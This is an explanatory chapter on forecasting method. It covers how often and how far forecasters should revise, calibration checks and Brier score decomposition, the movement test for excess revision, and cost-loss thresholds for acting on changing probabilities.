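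The evidence on confirmations is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They report that people who re-entered the same forecast more often were less accurate, but the simple correlation was only 0.04. People who confirmed often also tended to update often, and frequent updaters tended to score better, so the link with worse accuracy appears only when comparing people who updated equally often. Even then it was small, with a predicted Brier score of 0.35 for someone who confirms 1% of the time and 0.37 for someone who confirms 37% of the time. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also accounted for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

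Confirming a forecast could not have directly worsened anyone's score, because the tournament carried the old forecast forward anyway. Some people who confirmed often may have missed reasons to change their forecasts, but a forecaster who checks the news and finds nothing relevant is right to keep the same number.

### Simulating larger and smaller updates

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people had moved too far or not far enough by recalculating their forecasts with every update up to 30% smaller or larger. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% and then to 9% on whether Assad would lose power moved 20 points and then 36. With updates 30% smaller, those moves shrink to 14 and 25.2 points, so the forecasts become 25%, 39% and 13.8%. With updates 30% larger, they become 25%, 51% and 4.2%. The researchers then scored the last forecast in each series.

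Shrinking everyone's updates made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have scored better with larger updates, 25% with smaller ones and 10% with neither. People who made small updates would have improved their scores by 0.7% with larger ones, so even they were slightly too cautious.

The study therefore does not support the advice to make smaller updates, and the researchers explicitly warn against it. The project's training never included that advice either.

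Unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, the simulated last forecast depends only on the distance between the person's actual first and last forecasts. In the Assad example that distance is 16 points, and the detour to 45% makes no difference. The simulation therefore tests whether people finished too close to where they started, but not whether they moved back and forth too much on the way. They could do both, and their forecasts did move too much in total.

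Choosing people by how they update would matter much more than correcting their updates. People who made small updates averaged 0.22 on their last forecasts, compared with 0.29 for people who made large ones. Choosing this way could help a manager whose new analysts have no track record, or whose questions will take years to resolve. When the researchers added past accuracy to their model, the link between update size and future accuracy shrank by about three-quarters, and the link for update frequency roughly halved. A manager who already has good accuracy records will therefore learn less from how people update.

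### Do updating habits cause accuracy?

The project assigned training at random, which offers a partial test, although it didn't assign these forecasters to update in a particular way. Trained people's updates averaged 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained people. Trained people also made more forecasts per question (2.2 compared with 1.9), but that difference could have been due to chance.

Atanasov and colleagues used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through another variable that the treatment changes. Training reduced the size of updates by 0.22 standard deviations. Among people with the same training status, updates one standard deviation larger were associated with scores 0.13 worse. Multiplying the two gives 0.029, or 29% of training's total effect of 0.098, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. The same calculation for update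 frequency gives 17%, with an interval from −2% to 35%, so the true share could be zero.

The researchers conclude that training led people to make smaller updates, which made them more accurate. Random assignment supports the claim that training reduced the size of updates, but not the claim that smaller updates improved accuracy. The figure of 0.13 comes from comparing people who made small updates with people who made large ones, and these groups may have differed in other ways. The training taught people to look for base rates. If that improved their first forecasts, they would have made smaller updates and scored better even if the size of the updates had no effect on accuracy.

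The researchers offer this as one of three possible explanations, and it best fits their results on first forecasts. The second is that training made people read more closely and notice minor news, which would lead to many small updates. But people who made small updates did not read more news than others, and the two habits were only weakly related. The third is that people learned to average several sources instead of reacting to one, which is plausible but untested.

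The sample also included only people who updated on at least ten questions after the training. If training led some people to update who otherwise would not have, the comparison between trained and untrained people in the sample was no longer purely random.

Effort is another possible cause. Pay did not depend on accuracy, so people could choose how hard to work. In an earlier study of 743 of the project's forecasters, Mellers and colleagues treated frequent updating as a sign of engagement, along with the number of questions people tried and the time they spent on a question before forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters logged in more and clicked on more news links. These forecasters also knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness.

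Effort probably explains much of the link between frequent updating and accuracy, but updating is still useful because it replaces stale forecasts. Frequent updaters would probably have been somewhat more accurate even without the extra updates. Their second, third and fourth forecasts on a question each tended to be better than other people's corresponding forecasts, even though they usually made them earlier, when less was known about the outcome.

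Effort does not explain the link between small updates and accuracy. People who made small updates logged in less often and clicked on no more news than others, but they did better on tests of reasoning. Answering more questions also takes effort, but Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people who did so were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions and the Brier score. A forecaster with limited time may do better to follow a few questions closely than to answer many and forget them, though the evidence for this is also only correlational.

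Updating more often also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the researchers' model, an untrained person with otherwise average habits scores 0.39 with 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 with 2.8. The model uses the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain takes more additional forecasts than the last. Among 175 superforecasters, the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main sample and could have been due to chance, while the link between update size and accuracy was just as strong. The group was small, so frequency may still matter for superforecasters. But there is little reason to think that someone who already updates every few weeks would gain much by updating every day.

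### When small changes make forecasts worse

A study of business forecasting seems to contradict this. In many companies, software predicts the sales of each product and staff then adjust the figures by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often harmed it.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff at the four British-based companies they studied adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, and staff at one of them, a food company, adjusted 91%. Some of the changes were tiny, as if people wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts that came up early, then approved the later ones with little scrutiny when they got tired.

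Large adjustments did better, probably because a manager who makes a big change has to answer for it if it goes wrong, and so is likely to have reliable news of something missing from the software's data, such as a promotion. Outside the retailer, where staff often estimated how much stock to hold rather than likely sales, more than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward. Without any upward adjustments, the staff's changes would have reduced the average percentage error by over 20 points instead of 3.6.

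Atanasov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different results. The tournament forecasters were revising their own earlier judgements, which they may have understood better than the staff understood the software's figures. The forecasters also competed only on accuracy, while the staff may have wanted to look competent and attentive.

Fildes and colleagues compared each adjusted forecast with its unadjusted version, whereas the tournament study compared forecasters with one another. A good forecaster might rarely need a large update but still gain the most from those few. In the tournament simulation, people would have done slightly better with larger updates, so the study is closer to the business result than its headline finding about small steps suggests.

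The Brier score helps to explain why small changes are so often a waste of time. If the right probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected penalty for the error is:

2 × (f − p)²

Correcting a 20-point error improves a day's expected score by 0.08, a hundred times more than the 0.0008 gained by correcting a 2-point error. A new estimate also has its own error. If a forecaster's fresh estimates are typically 5 points out, replacing a forecast that is only 2 points out will usually make it worse. Someone whose estimates are typically 1 point out can still benefit from making the same correction. This may be why small revisions worked for skilled tournament forecasters but not for staff who were adjusting numbers without new information.

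Small errors add up if they are all in the same direction. A forecaster who ignores ten pieces of news that each justify a 2-point rise will end up 20 points too low.

Metaculus data also seem to count against updating. Across 1,374 resolved questions, the crowd's forecasts were less accurate on questions where they moved more in the second half of the question's life, with a correlation of 0.26 between movement and the Brier score. The correlation was similar across 33 questions about artificial intelligence, too few to rule out chance.

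Some questions are harder than others, so this does not mean that updating made the forecasts worse. If an event has a 3% chance of happening and everyone knows it, the expected Brier score is 0.06 and the forecast's expected total movement is 0.03. If the chance is 50%, the expected score is 0.50 and the expected movement is 0.25. Questions with more movement would therefore have worse scores even if every forecast were exactly right. Surprises strengthen the link because they cause large movements and give the earlier forecasts bad scores.

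The tournament study avoided both problems by comparing people on the same questions, and by measuring their habits on some questions and their accuracy on others. The Metaculus figures don't show whether an individual forecaster should update, but they are a reason to be wary of any crowd forecast that has been moving a lot.

### Deciding when to revise

None of these studies identifies the best interval between revisions, because none assigned people to different schedules. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one study in which 175 people forecast 11 events in five rounds, three weeks apart. Giving everyone the same schedule removes differences in how often people revise, but finding the best interval would require comparing groups on different schedules, such as weekly and monthly. Until someone runs that experiment, a forecaster can choose a schedule by estimating how far the forecast could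 drift between reviews.

The passage of time is the easiest part to plan for. After the coalition threat, the forecast that the prime minister will lose office is 40%. With a constant hazard and no further news, it should fall by about 3 or 4 points a month. A forecaster who revises monthly is never more than about 4 points too high, which worsens the expected daily score by at most 0.0035. With quarterly revisions, the forecast can be up to 12 points too high, which worsens the score by up to 0.029. A forecaster who never revises is 36 points too high by 1 December, which worsens it by 0.26. Weekly revisions would barely improve on monthly ones, so a scheduled monthly revision is enough to allow for the passage of time on this question.

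Some events need their own review, outside the regular schedule. Suppose most of the risk comes from a budget vote at the end of October. A forecaster who enters 33% on 1 October and does not return until January will still be at 33% after the government has won the vote, when the right figure is about 2.5%. That error worsens the forecaster's score by about 0.19 a day. The forecaster should plan to review the forecast on the day after the vote.

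Other important events, such as a minister resigning or the coalition partner leaving the cabinet, have no fixed date. A forecaster can list a few of these at the start, with a rough likelihood ratio for each, and set up news alerts for them. The list also makes it easier to ignore dramatic stories that have little to do with whether the prime minister will stay in office.

A forecast may also need to change because one of its assumptions was wrong. Suppose the forecaster discovers that in 6 of the 32 past exits, the prime minister had announced a resignation but was still in office at the end of the year. The rate falls from 32 to 26 exits in 160 country-years, and the starting probability from 18% to 15%. The forecaster should then apply the evidence again to the new starting probability. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for the coalition threat, the forecast becomes 35% instead of 40%. To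 make such mistakes easier to find, the forecaster can write down the main assumptions with the first forecast and check them at each review.

Fildes and Goodwin recommend never adjusting a forecast without an explicit, recorded reason. In their survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. In the prime minister forecast, "two more months have passed" and "the coalition partner has withdrawn its threat" are both good enough reasons. A forecaster who finds no such reason at a review should leave the number alone.

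## Checking a forecasting record

If a forecaster gives a prime minister a 15% chance of resigning and the prime minister resigns, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Errors become visible only across many forecasts. The forecaster can then compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, and check whether the revisions were too large or too small.

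### Grouping forecasts and counting outcomes

To check calibration, a forecaster sorts past forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and works out how often the events in each group happened. A graph of those shares against the stated probabilities is a *calibration curve*, and for perfectly calibrated forecasts it is a straight diagonal line. Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 yes-or-no questions using only three probabilities:

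| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The 10% forecasts were exactly right, but the 30% forecasts were too low and the 80% forecasts were too high. This forecaster was *overconfident* in the 30% and 80% groups because those probabilities were too far from 50%. Forecasters whose probabilities are too close to 50% are *underconfident*.

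If the forecaster revised, the check should use one forecast per question, because counting every day's forecast would treat one question as hundreds of separate tests. That forecast should come from a fixed time after the question opened, not a fixed time before it closed. For example, many prime ministers might each have a 40% chance of leaving during the year, with a constant hazard. A perfect forecaster's probability for those still in office falls to about 4% by 1 December. If each question closes when its prime minister leaves or the year ends, and the check uses the forecast from 30 days earlier, every forecast well above 4% will belong to a prime minister who left. Departures correctly given a 20% or 30% chance will seem to have happened every time.

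Small groups also mislead. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on 20 questions will see 13 or fewer of the events happen about 9% of the time, so the last row of the table could be bad luck. To measure a group's true share to within a distance d, with 95% confidence, a forecaster needs roughly this many questions:

4 × p(1 − p) / d²

For 80% forecasts, the formula gives 64 questions to get within 10 percentage points and 256 to get within 5. It assumes the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same war may be worth only two or three independent ones. Weather researchers rarely have to worry about having enough forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim used almost 13 million probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. A political forecaster who answers 50 questions a year would take five years to collect 250, even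 if every forecast fell into the same group.

With a short record, it is better to use two or three wide groups or compare totals. The forecasts in the table add up to 30 expected events (5 + 9 + 16), and 30 happened. Any total from 23 to 37 would have been unremarkable. The totals show no general lean towards yes or no, though the errors in two of the groups cancel out.

### Splitting the Brier score

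With one forecast per question, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Take a group in which the forecast was f and a share s of the events happened. The average squared error on the event is:

s(1 − f)² + (1 − s)f² = (f − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term on the right is the calibration error. The second depends only on how mixed the outcomes were within the group. If b is the share of events that happened across all the questions, the average of s(1 − s) over the groups equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (s − b)². That last average measures discrimination, because it is large when the groups' outcomes differ. Doubling everything to match the 0-to-2 scale gives, for the forecaster in the table:

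Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.34 = 0.42 − 0.095 + 0.015

Uncertainty, 2 × b(1 − b), depends on the questions, not the forecaster. Perfect calibration would have improved this score only from 0.34 to 0.325, so the forecaster has more to gain from learning to tell the cases apart. Some of that 0.015 difference is probably due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with this mix of forecasts would show an average calibration error of about 0.009 by chance, and using more groups would raise that figure.

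Someone who had said 30% on all 100 questions would have had perfect calibration but no discrimination. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who says 50% every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Likewise, a forecaster who gives every prime minister the base rate will be calibrated if the base rate holds, but will never identify the ones in trouble.

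### Weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and political experts

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from programmes in the United States that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

Commercial forecasts have a more mixed record. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The broadcaster's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. Overall they overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. Bickel and colleagues attribute this pattern to the company's policies and tools, and mention that it deliberately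 avoided forecasting 50%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 50% but has to give another number cannot be calibrated on those days.

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were almost as well calibrated as the weather forecasters. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of their forecasts from three years. On average, the volunteers gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time. The forecasts covered only 344 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 494,552 independent forecasts would.

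The largest errors came from people who claimed to be certain. Such claims made up 7.8% of forecasts and were right 84% of the time, whereas forecasts of 95% were right 90% of the time. Claims of certainty were especially unreliable soon after a question opened. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right 84% of the time but says 100% averages a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.27 for saying 84%. People's ratings of their own expertise did little to identify the well-calibrated forecasts.

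Moore and colleagues also compare Brier scores, which were 0.13 for meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts and 0.14 for the volunteers in the last week of a question. These similar scores don't show that the two groups were equally well calibrated, because a Brier score also depends on discrimination and on how uncertain the events were.

Intelligence analysts rarely state numbers, but one Canadian government unit did so in the internal versions of its reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 of its analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Outside experts judged what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. On the 0-to-1 scale, which gives half the values used above, their results were:

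0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Dividing discrimination by uncertainty gives 76%, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for. The figure was about 20% for the best of the political experts in Tetlock's early tournaments. The analysts' stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, a gap a quarter smaller than for Tetlock's experts. The analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

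The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two groups answered different questions. Some of the analysts' forecasts may have been easy, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to mark clearly right or wrong, but when Mandel and Barnes added these back with partial marks, the score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090. In a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill, because the analysts did just as well on the reports' most prominent judgements.

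Underconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. The researchers tried raising the odds of every forecast to the same power, and calibration was best at 2.2:

new odds = (old odds)^2.2

Raising the odds to a power of about 2.2 turns a forecast of 75%, which has odds of 3, into odds of 11.2, or 92%. This adjustment cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version that used only the unit's existing scale did almost as well, but it turned 90% into 100% and 10% into 0%, so a single surprise on one of those forecasts would get the worst possible score. The researchers also chose the power and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A forecaster who wants to try it should choose the power using half the questions and test it on the other half. An overconfident forecaster would need a power below 1.

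### Does feedback explain the differences?

According to Moore and colleagues, Tetlock's experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in probability, practice and, perhaps most importantly, quick and clear feedback. A weather forecaster who says 70% finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few months, the forecaster can easily tell if those 70% forecasts come true only half the time. A political expert may wait years for an answer and then argue that the event almost happened. Doctors can have a similar problem, since they have little reason to question their original forecast when a patient recovers.

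The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence. Intelligence organisations seldom score their forecasts, so the Canadian analysts did well without systematic feedback. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability helped, because analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous. Accountability could also explain why the analysts were cautious, especially on difficult and important subjects.

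In the Good Judgment Project, people saw their Brier scores regularly. Calibration improved within each year, but people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. Feedback may help most early on, or a single score may be too crude for people to see what to fix. With a calibration table, a forecaster can at least see which probabilities were too high or too low.

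### Checking how much forecasts moved

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still revise badly. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening and each signal points the right way 75% of the time. This person says 75% after every favourable signal and 25% after every unfavourable one. The event happens in 75% of the cases where they say 75%, so they are perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are no more accurate after ten signals than after one.

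The error shows up as too much movement. A rational forecaster's movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so movement over the whole question should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For the forgetful person, movement should average 0.25, but it would average 1.09 over ten signals and the final answer.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads:

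| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, and their average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The average movement must equal this value, even though none of the four paths has a movement of exactly 0.1875.

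The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's next forecast, q, equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It averages more than zero if forecasts above 50% tend to fall and forecasts below 50% tend to rise. Excess movement is therefore a sign that forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, as they do when people give too little weight to what they already knew.

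In the running example, the forecast starts at 18%, so expected movement is 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.148. If the prime minister survives the year, a forecaster who went from 18% to 40%, then 22% and finally 0% has a movement of 0.22² + 0.18² + 0.22², or 0.129. Another forecaster, who went from 18% to 60%, 25%, 55%, 20% and 0%, has a movement of 0.551, nearly four times the expected amount.

The second path looks bad but is weak evidence of irrationality. Movement is never negative, so if a rational forecaster had a movement of 0.551 or more in over 27% of cases, the average would exceed 0.148. This argument still allows a rational forecaster to move that much in up to 27% of cases, which is far too often to call such a path irrational. Under a tighter formula from Augenblick and Rabin, a single path starting at 18% would need a movement of about 2.1 to be suspicious at the usual 5% level.

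A surprising outcome also creates movement, even when the forecaster has made no mistake. A forecaster who stays at 18% until the question resolves has a movement of 0.03 if the prime minister survives and 0.67 if not. Little movement on one question is no evidence of a mistake either, because a forecast that correctly declines in small steps towards a deadline adds hardly any movement.

Over many questions, these accidents average out. The forecaster lists every forecast on each question in order, adds the answer as a final 0% or 100%, and divides the total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the standard significance test only if total movement is at least 3, which takes about 20 questions that start at 18%. A mild bias takes more questions to detect. When they simulated people who gave their old beliefs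 a weight of 0.95 instead of 1, the test detected the error in 9% of samples of 10 questions, 25% of samples of 30 and 70% of samples of 100.

### What the movement test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project | 291 | 1.20 |
| Baseball algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
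| Betfair betting exchange | 286,257 | 1.05 |

Forecasts in the Good Judgment Project moved 20% more than the forecasters' uncertainty fell. Careless data entry would also add movement, but it would explain the whole excess only if forecasts near 50% contained random errors of about 13 percentage points. Each person's excess movement was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year.

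In a separate analysis of the project's data, Atanasov and colleagues found that most of the excess movement came from people who made large updates. These people's forecasts moved more than expected by an average of 0.074 per question. For people who made small updates, the excess was 0.006, which could have been chance.

The baseball algorithm, from the statistics site FanGraphs, estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams in the same position won over roughly the past ten years. Its forecasts moved 7% too little. One possible reason is that the game had changed. If a late lead is safer now than in the older games, the algorithm's estimates will be too low for teams that are ahead late.

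The ratio for Betfair's prices was close to 1, and excluding the smallest trades lowered it to 1.01. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Augenblick and colleagues later found too much movement early in games and usually too little near the end. A forecaster with enough questions should therefore calculate the ratio separately for the early and late parts of each question.

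The excess movement in the Good Judgment Project is compatible with the simulation in which larger updates slightly improved people's final forecasts, because the simulation scored only those final forecasts. Suppose a forecaster goes from 18% to 50%, 20%, 45% and 10%, and the prime minister survives. The movement is 0.387, well above the 0.148 expected from a start at 18%. Making every update 30% larger would have improved the final forecast from 10% to 7.6%, but it would also have raised the movement to 0.64. Scaling every update by the same factor can't fix both problems, because this forecaster needs to swing less along the way and still finish further from 50%.

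A forecasting record can have a normal ratio and still contain errors. If someone correctly moves to 40% in January and then forgets the question, their expected movement from there is exactly 0.40 × 0.60, so the test will not detect the stale forecast. The test is also poor at detecting a bad starting probability. In the simulations, starting at 60% instead of the correct 50% hardly affected the results. Brier scores and calibration are better for finding these errors.

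### Do errors follow revisions?

Economists have another test, which works for forecasts of quantities such as inflation as well as for probabilities. It fits a straight line to a record of past revisions and the errors that followed:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Forecasters know how much they have revised, so a rational forecaster's revisions should not help predict the error, and b should be zero. If b is negative, outcomes tend to be lower than forecast after upward revisions and higher than forecast after downward ones, so the revisions were too large. If b is positive, the revisions were too small.

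Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, used the test on half a century of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks American forecasters about the economy every quarter. For individual forecasts of inflation a year ahead, b was −0.20. This means that if a forecaster's usual error is zero and they raise a forecast from 2% to 3%, inflation should be about 2.8% on average. Bordalo and colleagues independently found a similar result.

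The result is the opposite for the average of all the forecasters. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found that this average reacts too little to news, and Broer and Kohlhas confirmed it, with a b of +1.12 for inflation. When the average forecast rose from 2% to 3%, inflation tended to end up around 4.1%.

Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they have different information. Suppose inflation is about to rise by one point more than anyone expected, and each forecaster gets a rough private indication of this. If the indications are as uncertain as their existing forecasts, each forecaster should move halfway towards their own indication. Suppose they all move 60% of the way instead. Each has gone too far, because much of the indication was noise. But the noise differs from person to person and cancels in the average, which has moved only 60% of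 the way to the truth. In this example, b is −0.17 for individuals and +0.67 for the average.

A consensus that is slow to react therefore doesn't show that an individual forecaster's revisions are too small. Forecasters can also underreact to some information even when b is negative. Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters gave too much weight to the survey's previous average and to recent inflation, but too little to changes in unemployment and exchange rates. They think forecasters overrate their own information compared with other people's, and so misjudge how much they can learn from public data. Forecasters may also exaggerate their revisions to stand out, though Broer and Kohlhas argue that this cannot explain the mixture of overreaction and underreaction.

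The individual result also held for American forecasts of consumer prices and output, but not for forecasts of euro-area output, where b was +0.41 in a much shorter record.

To use the test on probabilities, the forecaster sets the outcome to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the forecaster's usual error is zero, a b of −0.2 would mean that after a rise of 20 percentage points, events happened 4 points less often than the new forecast implied. Random errors in typing or judging the numbers also make b negative, because the next forecast tends to undo them. Several revisions on one question share the same outcome, so they should be grouped in the calculation rather than counted as independent evidence.

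### Matching symptoms to corrections

These checks can reveal the same problem or different ones, and a pattern in a few dozen questions may be due to chance. A forecaster should test one correction at a time on new questions and keep the original figures for comparison.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| High forecasts come true too seldom and low ones too often | Overconfidence; too much trust in case details | Move new forecasts towards the base rate; avoid 0% and 100% |
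| High forecasts come true more often than stated and low ones less often | Underconfidence, perhaps from fear of a visible mistake | Move new forecasts away from 50%, by an amount tested on separate questions |
| Events happen less often than stated in every group | Base rate too high; forecasts not lowered as deadlines approach | Recount the reference class; schedule reductions for time passing |
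| Good calibration but little discrimination | Relying on the base rate alone | Look for evidence that differs between cases, and estimate its likelihood ratio |
| Movement well above the fall in uncertainty | Forgetting earlier evidence; overreacting to minor news | Start from the last forecast and its written reasons; check whether the news is new |
| Movement well below the fall in uncertainty | Reacting too little to news | Estimate likelihood ratios before looking at the current forecast |
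| Outcomes fall short after upward revisions and overshoot after downward ones | Revisions too large; random errors in the forecasts | Make a second estimate later and average the two |
| Outcomes overshoot after upward revisions and fall short after downward ones | Revisions too small | Compare each revision with the one its likelihood ratio requires |
| Normal movement but poor daily scores | Stale forecasts; a poor starting probability | Set review dates; score first forecasts separately |

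## Acting on a probability that keeps changing

Suppose a firm holds a government contract that any new prime minister would cancel. If the prime minister leaves this year, the firm will lose €100,000. It can pay €30,000 to reserve replacement work that would make up the whole loss.

If p is the probability that the prime minister leaves, doing nothing costs 100 × p on average, and the reservation costs 30 whatever happens. The firm should therefore pay when p is above 30%. In general:

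pay for protection when p > cost of protection / loss it prevents

This ratio is the *action threshold*. The firm should do nothing at January's starting forecast of 18% and reserve the work when the forecast reaches 40% after the coalition threat. If the replacement work offset only half the loss, the threshold would be 60%, and the firm should not pay to reserve it at 40%.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives it for the organiser of an outdoor event who can cancel before bad weather arrives. The model assumes calibrated forecasts. If events that a forecaster puts at 40% happen only 25% of the time, a firm that pays at 40% is wasting its money. The model also assumes that losing 100 is a hundred times as bad as losing 1. For a firm that the loss would bankrupt, it is worse than that, so the firm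 should pay at a lower probability than the model gives.

### The cost of changing back

By July the prime minister is still in office and the forecast has fallen to about 22%. At that probability, a firm without a reservation should not buy one for 30. But this firm has already spent the 30, and cancelling would recover only 10 while exposing it to an average loss of 22, so it should keep the reservation. Cancelling saves money only when the average loss, 100 × p, is less than 10, which means a forecast below 10%.

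The firm therefore has two thresholds, 10% and 30%, and should change nothing while the probability is between them. At 22%, a firm that bought protection in January is right to keep it, and a firm that has none is right not to buy it.

Suppose the forecast goes from 18% to 40%, 22%, 35% and 25%, and each change is justified. A firm that reserved above 30% and cancelled below it would reserve and cancel twice, spending 40 after refunds and ending up with no protection. If it instead waited for the forecast to fall below 10% before cancelling, it would reserve once, spend 30 and stay protected throughout. A decision should therefore change less often than the forecast behind it. With no further news and a constant hazard, the forecast falls below 10% in mid-October, and the firm should cancel then if the refund is still available.

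Economists call this kind of dependence on past decisions *hysteresis*. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The price at which it should enter is well above the price at which it should leave. The gap is wider than the direct costs of switching alone would justify, because a firm that waits can still switch later, when it knows more. Dixit found a significant gap even when those costs were small.

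### Waiting for the next forecast

At 40%, the firm should pay if it has to decide today. It may do better to wait. Suppose the coalition partner holds its party conference next week, and the forecaster sees a 40% chance that the forecast will then rise to 70% and a 60% chance that it will fall to 20%. The average is still 40%, as it must be. If the firm waits, it will pay 30 in the first case and accept an average loss of 20 in the second:

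0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24

Paying today costs 30, so waiting saves 6 on average. This saving, called the *value of information*, exists only because the news could change the decision. If the conference could move the forecast only to 50% or 35%, the firm would pay either way and gain nothing by waiting.

Waiting also has risks. The reservation may become more expensive, and if its price after the conference is above 45, the firm should pay today. The prime minister may also leave before the conference. If the later forecasts are still 70% and 20%, and the overall probability is still 40%, the firm should wait only if the chance of this early departure is below about 9%.

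The saving also depends on how hard it is to undo the purchase. With a full refund, the firm could reserve the work today and cancel if the forecast fell to 20%, which would also cost 24 on average and protect it in the meantime. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for making it early needs to be. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) applies this to projects that a company cannot undo. Investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, a loss that the usual rule of investing if the benefits exceed the costs leaves out. In the paper's simulations, that chance has significant value.

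Jewson and colleagues' event organiser faces the same choice. Cancelling Saturday's event is cheaper on Thursday than on Friday, but Friday's forecast will be better. The organiser first works out what to do on Friday for each possible forecast, then uses those answers to decide what to do on Thursday. Besides Thursday's probability of bad weather, this requires the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling, and the chance of bad weather if it is not. In the firm's case, the equivalent figures are 40% and 20%.

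Past forecasts can supply both figures, because well-calibrated forecasts change by a predictable amount on average. If temperature forecasts issued on Thursday have a typical error of 5 degrees, and those issued on Friday for the same date have one of 4, the typical change between them should be 3 degrees, because 5² − 4² = 3² (all three are standard deviations). Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts. It generally led to better decisions than three simpler rules, though the best of those rules beat it under some settings. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, argue that forecast providers should consider publishing how much their forecasts tend to change. A political forecaster can add a similar sentence to the 40%: "next week's conference will probably move this to about 70% or 20%."

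### When to stop gathering evidence

A decision-maker who can keep gathering evidence has to choose when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the standard method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The decision-maker multiplies the likelihood ratios together as evidence arrives and stops when the product crosses one of two boundaries. For a test that accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the boundaries are about 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19.

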